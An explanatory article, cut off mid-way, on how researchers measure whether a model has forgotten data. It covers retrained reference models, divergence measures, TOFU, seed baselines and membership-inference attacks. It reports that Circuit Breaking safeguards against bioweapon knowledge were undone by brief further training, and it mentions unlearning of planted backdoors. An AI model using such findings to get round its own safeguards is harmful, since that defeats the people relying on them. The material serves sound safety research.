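# Measuring whether a model has forgotten a subject: comparison with a retrained model, measures that avoid retraining, and tests by prompting

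## What does it mean for a model to have forgotten a subject?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer retains what it learned from a chosen part of its training data. The name dates from a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Early work responded to privacy law, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to demand that companies erase their personal data. Researchers have since also used the name for removing copyrighted novels, artistic styles, knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and backdoors that an attacker planted. A model stores what it has learned in numerical parameters, with no separate entry for each fact, so nobody can look up a person's record to delete it or to confirm that it is gone. Researchers have to infer from measurements whether the model has forgotten, and the right measurement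 depends on what "forgotten" means.

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes mostly historical fiction. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, by training it further on all 4,000 pairs. Its score for word overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.36 to 0.98. Before fine-tuning, the model had not been trained on anything about these authors but still reproduced about a third of the wording, presumably because questions and answers share names and stock phrases. A model can therefore score well above zero on this measure without knowing the subject.

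Because the authors are fictitious, the model can only have learned about them from fine-tuning. Suppose it must now forget twenty of them, including Montenegro. The *original model* is the current one, fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs. The 400 pairs about the twenty authors are the *forget set*, and the other 3,600 are the *retain set*. Applying an unlearning method to the original model produces the *unlearned model*. The *retrained model* is a fresh copy of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned by the same recipe on the retain set alone, so it has never been trained on anything about Montenegro.

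### Removing influence and removing the subject

People who want a model to forget a subject may want to remove the influence of certain training examples, leaving the model as if it had never been trained on them. Or they may want the model to be unable to produce or use knowledge of the subject, whichever examples taught it.

A model can meet one of the two goals without meeting the other. Suppose the Montenegro request is narrowed so that the forget set contains only the pair about her genre, while another pair, still in the retain set, mentions a prize for one of her historical novels. A model retrained without the genre pair has none of that pair's influence, by construction, but it could well answer "historical fiction" anyway. The opposite can happen with the full forget set if the original model is trained to reply "I do not know the answer" to every question about her, which is one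 of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried. Her genre disappears from the replies, but the model may still assign "historical fiction" a far higher probability than "romance". If it does, the training on her biography still influences the model.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the two goals separate names. "Untraining" is their word for removing the influence of the given examples, and they keep "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent. How much untraining changes depends on how far the model had memorised the examples, which they measure with a score from earlier work by Feldman:

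$$\operatorname{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, $f$ is a model produced by the training procedure, and the probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. If a picture of a cat is mislabelled "chair", models trained on it may well output "chair", while models trained without it will not, so the score is high. An ordinary cat picture with the right label scores close to zero, because models can learn the same thing from the other cat pictures in the data. Untraining an ordinary cat picture therefore changes the model very little, and a correct answer on that picture afterwards is not a sign that untraining failed.

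Removing the concept "cat" would take a large change. Triantafillou and colleagues define success in that case by comparison with a different retrained model, one that never trained on any example of the concept, including the many outside the forget set. The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every example of the concept. This is easy to arrange for an invented author with twenty pairs, but not for "toxic language", where an unlearning method has to generalise from the examples it gets. Methods made for untraining often fail to generalise this way. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which such methods failed badly when the forget set held only part of the corrupted data.

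A model can generate material resembling the data it was meant to forget even if it was never trained on that data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contained no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse, so it is equivalent to a model retrained without them. It still generates images resembling him when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", because the training set includes people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. Similarly, a text model that has seen many phone numbers may generate one it has never seen.

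### The formal definition

Training involves chance. Different random seeds give different starting parameters and a different order of examples, and so a different finished model, which means that "the retrained model" is really a distribution over possible models. The definition of exact unlearning is a statement about that distribution. In the notation of Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, $D$ is the training data, $F$ the forget set and $R = D \setminus F$ the retain set. $\Theta_R$ is the random model that comes from training on $R$, and $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model. Unlearning is exact if, for every $D$ and every $F$ within it,

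$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the probability distribution of the model's parameters. Short of actually retraining, hardly any method achieves this for a large model, so most work settles for a tolerance. A common version borrows its form from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one record. For every set $S$ of possible models,

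$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\Theta_R \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta' \in S] + \delta.$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small extra allowance for rare events. When both are zero, the condition is the same as exact unlearning. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, a property that 20% of retrained models have must appear in between 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearned models. The condition must hold for all datasets and all forget sets, so an experiment with one forget set can disprove but not prove a claim that a method meets it.

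Yoon and colleagues also allow the comparison to use behaviour instead of parameters. For a fixed set of prompts and a fixed way of sampling replies, they ask whether the two distributions of replies are close. They leave the choice of distance open, but one side of the comparison always comes from retraining without the forget set.

### Two distances between distributions

Two distances come up again and again in this field. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution $P$ from a distribution $Q$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how much likelier each outcome is under $P$ than under $Q$:

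$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are equal, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value. If $Q$ gives zero probability to something that happens under $P$, it is infinite. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence repairs both defects by measuring how far each distribution lies from their average, $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

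It is symmetric, and with logarithms to base 2 it always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose that only two answers about Montenegro's genre are possible, historical fiction and romance. The retrained model has no information about the genre and gives each answer a probability of 0.5; call this distribution $P$. An unlearned model still gives the correct answer, historical fiction, a probability of 0.9 and romance 0.1; call this $Q$. With base-2 logarithms, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is about 0.74 and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ about 0.53. The average distribution $M$ is 0.7 to 0.3, and the JS divergence is about 0.15. If the unlearned model instead gives romance a probability of 1, it never answers correctly, whereas a model with no knowledge of Montenegro would sometimes guess right. A test that only checks for "historical fiction" in the reply would count this as perfect forgetting, but the JS divergence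 from the retrained model is now about 0.31, twice as large as before, and $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite.

KL divergence belongs to a large family, the f-divergences, which Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, write as

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \int f\!\left(\frac{dP}{dQ}\right)dQ,$$

the average under $Q$ of some convex function $f$ of the ratio between the two probabilities, with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(t) = t\log t$ gives KL. Choosing $f(t)=\max(t-e^{\varepsilon},0)$ gives the "hockey-stick" divergence, and keeping that below $\delta$ in both directions is the same thing as the epsilon-delta condition above. So the tolerance in the definition and the distances that people compute in practice are close relatives, though a small value of one does not automatically mean a small value of another.

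### Is "unlearning" the right word?

Much of the work on "machine unlearning" in language models never compares the model with a retrained one. Yoon and colleagues argue that the term should only mean matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set, and that most of what language-model researchers call unlearning is something else. Some methods make chosen sentences less probable. Others scramble the model's internal representations on certain inputs, overwrite one fact with another, or train the model to refuse. Filters outside the model block its replies and leave its parameters unchanged. Yoon and colleagues say all of these can be useful, but a low score on questions about the subject is evidence that the model doesn't produce the answers to those questions, not that the forget set no longer influences it.

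They ask researchers who claim to have removed influence to name a reference model and state where it came from. If full retraining costs too much, they accept a substitute, such as a checkpoint from before the forget set entered training or a smaller retraining study, provided that the researchers state what it approximates. They also ask that the tests cover *derived capabilities*, meaning skills that the model learned from the forget set and that extend beyond its examples.

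Yoon and colleagues' main example is a company that trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces generated by another firm's model, without permission, and later has to unlearn them. The company could train its model to refuse every problem in that dataset. The model would then pass a test built from those problems, but it might still solve new ones as well as before. Whether it should depends on how well a model retrained without the traces does. If the retrained model is worse at mathematics, a properly unlearned model must become worse too, but if it is just as good, the skill came from elsewhere and may stay. Yoon and colleagues do not count a method as unlearning if it deliberately preserves the skill that the traces gave.

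The argument about evidence seems right to me as stated, whatever one thinks of the vocabulary.

Triantafillou and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for the same goal that Yoon and colleagues want to exclude from it. Their disagreement over the word reflects a substantive one. Yoon and colleagues treat removing a subject as a matter of policy, in which somebody decides what the model may output. Triantafillou and colleagues think a retrained model can serve as the reference for removing a subject too, as long as one can say which training examples belong to the subject.

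One can identify which data are about an invented author, but this is harder for Spider-Man. Bogen and colleagues, for example, ask whether photographs of people in Halloween costumes count. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) describe a still harder case, in which a model has unlearned how to make biological weapons and a user asks whether Botox, which is botulinum toxin, is an appropriate treatment for migraine. The toxin is both a medicine and a possible weapon, so it is unclear what a good unlearned model should answer. For broad subjects like this one, someone has to decide what the subject includes before anyone can retrain a model, which favours the view of Yoon and colleagues.

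There is also a case for ignoring influence altogether. If the danger is that a user obtains instructions for a weapon, all that matters is whether the model outputs them. Yoon and colleagues concede that keeping the model from disclosing something is often enough when the only aim is to control outputs. The case is stronger for copyright. American courts ask whether an output is substantially similar to a protected work, and a model retrained without the work can still produce such an output, as CommonCanvas does with Mickey Mouse. A model that matches the retrained one may therefore still infringe.

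Privacy can be a reason to suppress a model's output or to remove what the model learned. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to keep certain links out of its search results in Europe, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. But if a person objects that a company trained on her data without consent, preventing the model from producing output about her doesn't address her complaint.

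The output standard requires the material to be absent from a model's outputs, which is hard to verify because no one can try every prompt. Material that seems absent often returns when the prompt is paraphrased or translated, or when the model is trained a little further. The strength of a claim that a model no longer produces something therefore depends on how thoroughly people have tried to elicit it.

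Researchers measure forgetting in three ways. The first is to compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. Hu and colleagues call this the "gold standard" but say it is typically impractical for language models, because retraining is expensive and the original data may be unavailable. The second is to compare the unlearned model with a substitute that takes less compute to produce, such as the randomly initialised model in the zero retrain forgetting metric. The third is to prompt the unlearned model about the subject and score its answers.

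## Why is a retrained model the usual standard, and how is one made?

A model that has forgotten Carmen Montenegro should behave as it would have if it had never been trained on her twenty questions and answers. Counterfactual claims like this are usually hard to check. A doctor, for example, can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. But researchers can remove the forget set from the training data, train another model by the same recipe and observe how it behaves.

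Without a retrained model, evaluators have to guess how a model ignorant of the subject would behave. Such a model would seldom get every question wrong, although that is the natural guess.

### The target is seldom zero

*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) reports how much Llama-2-7B's answers to the TOFU questions about the twenty forgotten authors overlap in wording with the correct answers. The original model scores 0.99 and the retrained model scores 0.40.

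The score is ROUGE-L recall, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and the correct answer, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the number of words in the correct answer. TOFU's question about Montenegro is "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?" The correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", which has ten words, six of them already in the question. A reply that repeats this sentence but ends it with "Romance" matches eight of the ten words and scores 0.8 although the genre is wrong, while the one-word reply "Romance" scores zero.

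The score depends heavily on the style of the reply, which the retrained model has learned. Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to write detailed, self-contained answers and to put the author's full name in each question, and the retrained model was trained on 3,600 question-answer pairs in this style about other authors. That may be why it scores a little above the 0.36 that Llama-2-7B gets before any fine-tuning. But the two figures come from different papers and different samples of questions, so the gap may mean nothing.

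Some of the 0.40 may also come from correct guesses. GPT-4 generated each author's name to suit a birthplace, a gender and a year of birth, so a model can infer something about the birthplace from the name alone. An unlearned model can make the same inference even if it has forgotten everything it learned about the author.

The probability that the retrained model assigns to the correct answer also stays above zero. TOFU takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words and word fragments) to adjust for length. On questions about the forgotten authors, this mean is 0.99 for the original model and 0.15 for the retrained one.

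The same reasoning applies when nobody can retrain the model. In another experiment, Cha and colleagues made GPT-Neo language models unlearn sets of 32 passages from their training data. They counted a set as forgotten once the model predicted it no better than unseen validation text. Before unlearning, the version with 1.3 billion parameters predicted 92% of the tokens in the passages correctly. When they adjusted all its parameters to unlearn the passages, they stopped at about 30% rather than zero, because a model can predict much ordinary English without having read it. However, unseen text is a rougher guide than a retrained model. The passages came from a collection of text that is unusually easy to extract from a language model, and some of them may be easy to predict even for a model that never saw them.

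### Forgetting too much

If the target is 0.40, an unlearned model that scores 0.04 has missed it by as much as one that scores 0.76. Many unlearning methods overshoot in this way because they have no built-in stopping point. Cha and colleagues' own method, LoKU, minimises the following loss for each token $x_t$ of a forget-set text:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 + p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \max_{v \neq x_t} p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

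Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before the token, and $v$ ranges over all other tokens. Minimising this loss makes the right token less probable and the most likely alternative more probable. The loss is lowest when the right token has a probability of zero. It doesn't depend on what a retrained model would do, so training can push the right token's probability below the 0.15 that the retrained model gives it.

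Their results on TOFU show this. LoKU leaves the model's existing parameters fixed and trains an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. The adapter's rank determines how many parameters it has. The table also includes a model they trained to reply with variants of "I don't know", using a method they label DPO.

| Llama-2-7B | Word overlap, forgotten authors | Probability of correct answer, forgotten authors | Word overlap, other authors |
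|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Retrained model | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| LoKU, rank 4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| LoKU, rank 8 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| LoKU, rank 16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| DPO, rank 16 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

The rank-16 LoKU model fails TOFU's test for a match with the retrained model, even though it appears to have forgotten the most when judged by word overlap alone. Its forget quality, the p-value from that test, is below one in a hundred million, compared with 0.29 at rank 4.

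The rank-16 model answers questions about the other 180 authors almost as well as before. Its replies about the 20 forgotten authors share hardly any words with the correct answers, not even words it could copy from the question, so anyone who asked about all 200 authors could pick out the 20. The retrained model also does worse on those 20, but in the way it would on any author it had never read about.

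Cha and colleagues compare this to the *Streisand effect*, an idea they cite from earlier work on image classifiers by Golatkar and colleagues. The name comes from the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house drew far more attention to it. In unlearning, the effect occurs when a model behaves so oddly on the forgotten material that people can tell what was removed. If a person has asked a company to erase her data, an outsider can infer from the model's odd silence about her that the company once had the data and that somebody wanted it gone.

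A model can also overshoot on one measure and undershoot on another. The DPO model in the last row has lower word overlap than the retrained model but still gives the correct answers a probability of 0.94.

Cha and colleagues found their overshoot because they had a retrained model to compare with. As they point out, a company that unlearns data in practice won't have one, so it has no obvious way to tell when to stop.

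### Repeating all of the training, or only the last stage

For a small image classifier, researchers can repeat all of training on the retain set. This gives exactly the counterfactual the definition needs, if they have identified the forget set correctly. It also takes little enough compute to do many times. Maini and colleagues describe the guidelines of a 2023 NeurIPS machine unlearning competition, which involved training and forgetting on more than 500 copies of a model. They rule this out for language models as too expensive. Experiments on small classifiers don't show whether a method that matches the retrained model at that size would also match it in a model thousands of times larger.

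TOFU avoids most of the computation of full retraining by repeating only the fine-tuning, which takes five passes through the question-answer pairs. Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two A6000 workstation graphics processors.

This reference does not cover pretraining, the much longer stage in which a language model learns from web text. Maini and colleagues call this a limitation by design. It does no harm with invented authors, but it would matter a great deal with a real one. If the fine-tuning were repeated without her pages, the "retrained" model would still know her from pretraining. Facts from fine-tuning may also be easier or harder to remove than facts that a model picked up from scattered web pages months earlier in training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) note in *Hubble*, a study of memorisation, that models memorise differently in the two stages.

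Training retain-only adapters takes even less compute. Researchers freeze the base model and train one adapter on all the data to make the original model, then a second adapter on the retain set to make the reference. In LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, a layer with weights $W$ computes $Wx + BAx$ instead of $Wx$, and training changes only the two thin matrices $A$ and $B$. In Cha and colleagues' GPT-Neo experiments, such adapters held between 0.7% and 1.6% of the parameters. The reference again contains everything the frozen model had learned. The thin matrices also limit how much training can change the model, so an original model built this way may have learned the forget set less thoroughly than it would have with full fine-tuning. An unlearning method that removes the forget set's influence from such a model may not remove it from a fully fine-tuned one.

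### Pretraining without the subject

A reference that covers pretraining requires pretraining a language model at least twice. Two groups did this in 2025 and released their models, though neither did it to test unlearning.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model saw unfiltered data. For the others, they flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strong filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter sent some of them to a small classifier, which could let them back in. Filtering with the classifier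 added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, so nearly all the computation needed to make such a reference model goes into training it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. The test had the same problem as word overlap in TOFU. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but they found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, and compared the probability it assigned to each one. The filtered models scored at chance on that version, and did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

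The filtered models could still answer biology questions well when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. This should be expected of a model that can use text in its prompt but was never trained on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models treated by Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on harmful text. Those models resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. By the standard of the retrained model, this is another overshoot, though a company worried about weapons might well prefer it.

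Further training separated the two kinds of model more sharply. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the subject. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on the subject unchanged, but quickly undid Circuit Breaking. The Wikipedia text can't have taught the Circuit Breaking models much about bioweapons, so they must have had the knowledge all along. The filtered models also give a standard for relearning tests, which measure how fast forgotten material returns during brief further training. A model equivalent to one that never learned the subject should learn it as slowly as the filtered models do.

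As references, these models may set the target too low, because O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little. The models therefore missed a lot of harmless biology as well, and a model retrained on everything except the dangerous documents would probably know more. The filtered models also come close to a reference for removing a subject, in the sense of the previous section, and someone had to define that subject with a word list. The models are weak by current standards, and the researchers tested them on one subject.

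Wei and colleagues added known texts to the training data instead of removing a subject from it. Their Hubble models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each combination has a "standard" model and a "perturbed" model, whose training data also contained book passages, invented biographies and questions from standard tests. The inserted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller dataset. Wei and colleagues had first removed 7,540 documents that matched any of the inserted text. If the inserted text is the forget set, the perturbed model is the original model and the standard model is the retrained one.

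This pair is cleaner than filtering can give, because the researchers know exactly which texts are in the forget set and how often each appeared. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts assigned zero provide a second kind of reference within a single model. Because the assignment was random, the model's average score on them is roughly what it would have scored on the inserted texts without having seen them. This substitute is imperfect, because inserting some questions can change the answers to others. On WinoGrande, one of the inserted tests, perturbed models did worse than standard models even on questions that neither had seen.

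How much there is to forget varies greatly across these models. When an attacker already knew most of a biography and asked the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens for the rest, 16 copies of the biography in the training data were enough for accuracy close to 100%. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker knew only the name. The same model assigned significantly higher probability to Wikipedia passages inserted four times than to unseen ones, but a test of whether it could recite the passages found no difference until they were inserted 16 times. For the passages inserted four times, a researcher who used only the recitation test would have concluded that the original and retrained models already agreed.

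How well a model remembers a text also depends on when the text appears in training. In six further runs with the smaller model, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during only part of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memory of them, whereas texts from the last quarter were easier to extract than usual. A model can thus end up close to the retrained one without any unlearning, so an unlearning method tested on early data may be credited with forgetting that later training had already caused.

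Even Hubble's larger dataset is a thirtieth the size of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. Nobody is likely to train a matching pair of models on that much data just to check an unlearning method, so evidence from pretrained references will probably keep coming from small models.

### Why one retrained model is not enough

Retrained models differ from one random seed to the next. Suppose one retrained model gives "historical fiction" a probability of 0.4 as Montenegro's genre, with the rest on "romance", and another gives it 0.6. Neither has any information about her, so the difference is due to chance. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is about 0.03. Someone who had only the first model for comparison might conclude that an unlearned model that gives 0.6 retained a trace of Montenegro, although it matches the second retrained model exactly.

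The *seed baseline* is the distance between two retrained models that differ only in their seed. It is the smallest distance that one can reasonably ask of an unlearning method, because retraining itself does no better. With $k$ retrained models $R_1, \dots, R_k$, an unlearned model $U$ and a distance $d$, one can compare two averages:

$$b = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(R_i, R_j) \qquad\text{and}\qquad u = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} d(U, R_i)$$

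The first is the seed baseline and the second is the unlearned model's distance from the retrained models. In the example, an unlearned model that still gives "historical fiction" 0.9 has an average distance of about 0.15, five times the baseline, so chance is a poor explanation. A model that gives it 0.5 is closer to each retrained model than the two are to each other.

Given enough questions, a statistical test will find a difference between almost any two models, including two retrained ones, so testing against a single retrained model isn't enough. Maini and colleagues noted that two models retrained with different seeds might assign different probabilities to the same answer, so their test uses a ratio between the probabilities of wrong and right answers instead of the raw probabilities. This ratio may vary less between seeds, but measuring how much less requires training several models.

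The seed's effect depends on how much of the training the researchers repeat. If they repeat only the fine-tuning, every retrained model starts from the same pretrained parameters, and the seed affects little more than the order of the examples. The baseline difference between retrained models will probably be smaller than if each had gone through its own pretraining, which makes it a stricter target. Pretraining several models that differ only in seed is expensive. Hubble's eight main models cover eight different combinations of size, data and insertion, with one training run for each, so researchers can't use them to measure how far two standard models would differ by chance.

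## How is an unlearned model compared with a retrained one?

The formal definition of unlearning concerns distributions over all possible models. Nobody can inspect these directly, so in practice researchers retrain one or more models and compare particular outputs with the unlearned model's. The result depends heavily on which outputs they choose, because two models can agree on one measure and differ widely on another.

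### Accuracy gaps

For image classifiers, researchers usually start by measuring both models' accuracy on three sets of images: the forget set, the retain set and a test set that neither model trained on. For each set, they take the absolute difference between the two accuracies. They often average the three differences into a single "average gap", where zero is the best score.

In the invented figures below, three unlearned models all have an average gap of 3 points.

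| Percentage correct | Forget set | Retain set | Test set | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 75 | 99 | 74 | |
| Unlearned model A | 84 | 99 | 74 | 3 |
| Unlearned model B | 66 | 99 | 74 | 3 |
| Unlearned model C | 75 | 93 | 71 | 3 |

Model A still retains information about some of the pictures it was meant to forget. Model B does worse on the forget set than a model that never saw it, which is the overshoot described in the previous section. Model C matches the retrained model on the forget set, but unlearning has damaged its performance everywhere else. Someone who read only the last column would think the three had done equally well. Keeping the signs when averaging would be even more misleading, since 9 points too many on one set would cancel 9 points too few on another.

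Opposite errors can also cancel within a single set. Suppose the forget set has 200 images and the retrained model gets 150 right. The unlearned model also gets 150 right, but these are the 50 that the retrained model misses and 100 of the 150 that the retrained model gets right. The accuracy gap is zero, although the models disagree on half the images. Two retrained models also disagree on some images by chance, so a researcher has to compare the number of disagreements with the seed baseline. If the number is well above that baseline, the 50 images that only the unlearned model gets right are a fair sign of remaining memory.

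### Distances between output probabilities

Accuracy also ignores confidence. Suppose the retrained model gives an image in the forget set a probability of 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", while the unlearned model gives 0.9 and 0.1. Both models correctly predict "cat", so the image adds nothing to the accuracy gap, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their outputs is about 0.12. Researchers average this divergence over the forget set to get a score. Some use KL divergence or the plain difference between the probabilities instead.

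The mean can again hide large differences on a few images. A mean JS divergence of 0.02 over 200 images could come from a tiny difference on every image, or from complete disagreement between the models on four images and exact agreement on the other 196. If each image is of a different person, the second case is a serious failure for four people.

The calculation is harder for a language model because there are too many possible replies to a question to compare them all, whereas a classifier with ten classes has only ten probabilities to compare. Researchers can instead take a fixed text, such as the correct answer, and compare the two models' probabilities for the next token at each position. This only measures how the models differ along that text, which causes a problem discussed later in this section.

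One could also measure the distance between the two models' parameters instead of comparing their outputs. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, explain why this works badly. Reordering the neurons in a layer can change a network's parameters a lot without changing its behaviour. The distance also varies with the random seed, and nobody knows how small it must be for unlearning to count as successful. Comparing whole distributions of parameters would account for the randomness, but requires many retrained and unlearned models.

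### Membership inference

Membership inference turns the comparison into a guessing game. In the version that Hayes and colleagues define for unlearning, a challenger trains a model, makes it unlearn a forget set, and tosses a coin to decide whether to pick an example from the forget set or one that the model never trained on. An attacker, who knows the training and unlearning procedures, receives the example and the unlearned model and guesses which kind of example it is. If unlearned models have the same distribution as retrained ones, no attacker can do better than the 50% accuracy of blind guessing.

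If an attacker is right only half the time, the model may be perfectly unlearned, or the attacker may be poor. Hayes and colleagues argue that much of the unlearning literature had relied on poor attackers.

Most of those attacks apply one rule to every example, and Hayes and colleagues call them *population* attacks. The strongest they tried, designed by Kurmanji and colleagues, trains a simple classifier to tell half of the forget set from an equal number of unseen test examples, using the unlearned model's outputs. It then tests the classifier on the held-out examples from both groups.

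A high probability is an unreliable sign that a model trained on an example, because examples differ in difficulty. A model that never trained on an easy picture of a dog might still give it the right label with a probability of 0.95, while a model that never trained on an odd picture might give its label only 0.31. After unlearning the odd picture, models might typically still give it 0.8. A rule that looks only for high probabilities will wrongly flag the easy picture and may miss the odd one. An attacker who knows how models usually treat the odd picture will see 0.8 as a strong sign that the model trained on it.

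Hayes and colleagues built such a *per-example* attack, U-LiRA, by adapting an earlier one by Carlini and colleagues. For one example $x$ with label $y$, it works like this:

1. Train many "shadow" models on random datasets that include the example, and apply the unlearning method to each to remove it.
2. Train shadow models without the example.
3. For every shadow model, record the probability $w$ of the right label, rescaled as $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$ so that the values spread out more like a bell curve.
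4. Fit one normal distribution to the values from the unlearned models, with mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$, and another to the values from models that never had the example, with $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$.
5. Take the same rescaled value $o$ from the model under attack and compute

$$p_{\text{member}} = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)},$$

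where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the normal curve at $o$. If the result is above one half, the attacker guesses that the model trained on the example and then unlearned it.

For the odd dog picture, 0.8 rescales to about 1.4 and 0.31 to about −0.8. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and the model under attack gives the right label a probability of 0.73, which rescales to 1.0, then $p_{\text{member}}$ is about 0.82. If unlearning were perfect, the two curves would be identical and $p_{\text{member}}$ would always be one half.

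To test the attack, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per classifier, with 200 images from a single class in each set. This produced 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half as shadow models and half as targets.

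Before any unlearning, both kinds of attack were right more than 78% of the time. Against the two best unlearning methods, SCRUB and SPARSITY, the population attack was right less than 55% of the time, which looks like nearly complete forgetting. U-LiRA generally did better against the same models, even though the population attack had the advantage of learning from outputs of the model it was attacking. Hayes and colleagues found a similar difference on PaLM 2, a language model from Google.

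The per-example results also showed that several methods made some forgotten images harder to identify and others easier, opposite errors that an average can hide. With SCRUB and SPARSITY, unlearning also increased the exposure of more than half of the images in the *retain* set, which nobody had asked to delete. Hayes and colleagues attribute part of this to a model unlearning some examples faster than others, so that any single stopping point comes too late for some and too early for the rest. They tried a simple way of choosing a stopping point for each example, but it didn't help.

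U-LiRA is only one attack, and it uses only the probability of the right label, so a model could retain a picture it was meant to forget in some way the attack misses. The attack proves that unlearned and retrained models differ if it succeeds, but a failure only somewhat tightens the limit on how much they differ. It also requires hundreds of trained models, which rules it out for most language models.

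### TOFU's truth ratio

Maini and colleagues designed a test for TOFU that needs only one retrained model, and researchers still use it widely. It comes in three sizes, in which the model has to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 question-answer pairs).

For each question about a forgotten author, the test computes a *truth ratio*. Fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the training answer unusually probable, so Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the right answer and then write five wrong answers in the same form. For Carmen Montenegro's genre, the paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one of the wrong answers ends in "Romance" instead. With $q$ for the question, $\tilde a$ for the paraphrase, $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of wrong answers and $|a|$ for the number of tokens in an answer,

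$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal{A}} P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

The exponents adjust for length. If a model gives the paraphrase an adjusted probability of 0.4 and the wrong answers 0.1 on average, the ratio is 0.25. The ratio falls as the model gives the right answer more probability relative to the wrong ones.

In the LoKU experiments on Llama-2-7B described in the previous section, the average ratio for the 400 forgotten questions was 0.51 for the original model and 0.67 for the retrained one. One might expect a model with no information about an author to average about 1. The retrained model's average may be lower because some questions happen to hint at the right answer, or because the wrong answers read a little less naturally than the right ones.

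### From truth ratios to a p-value

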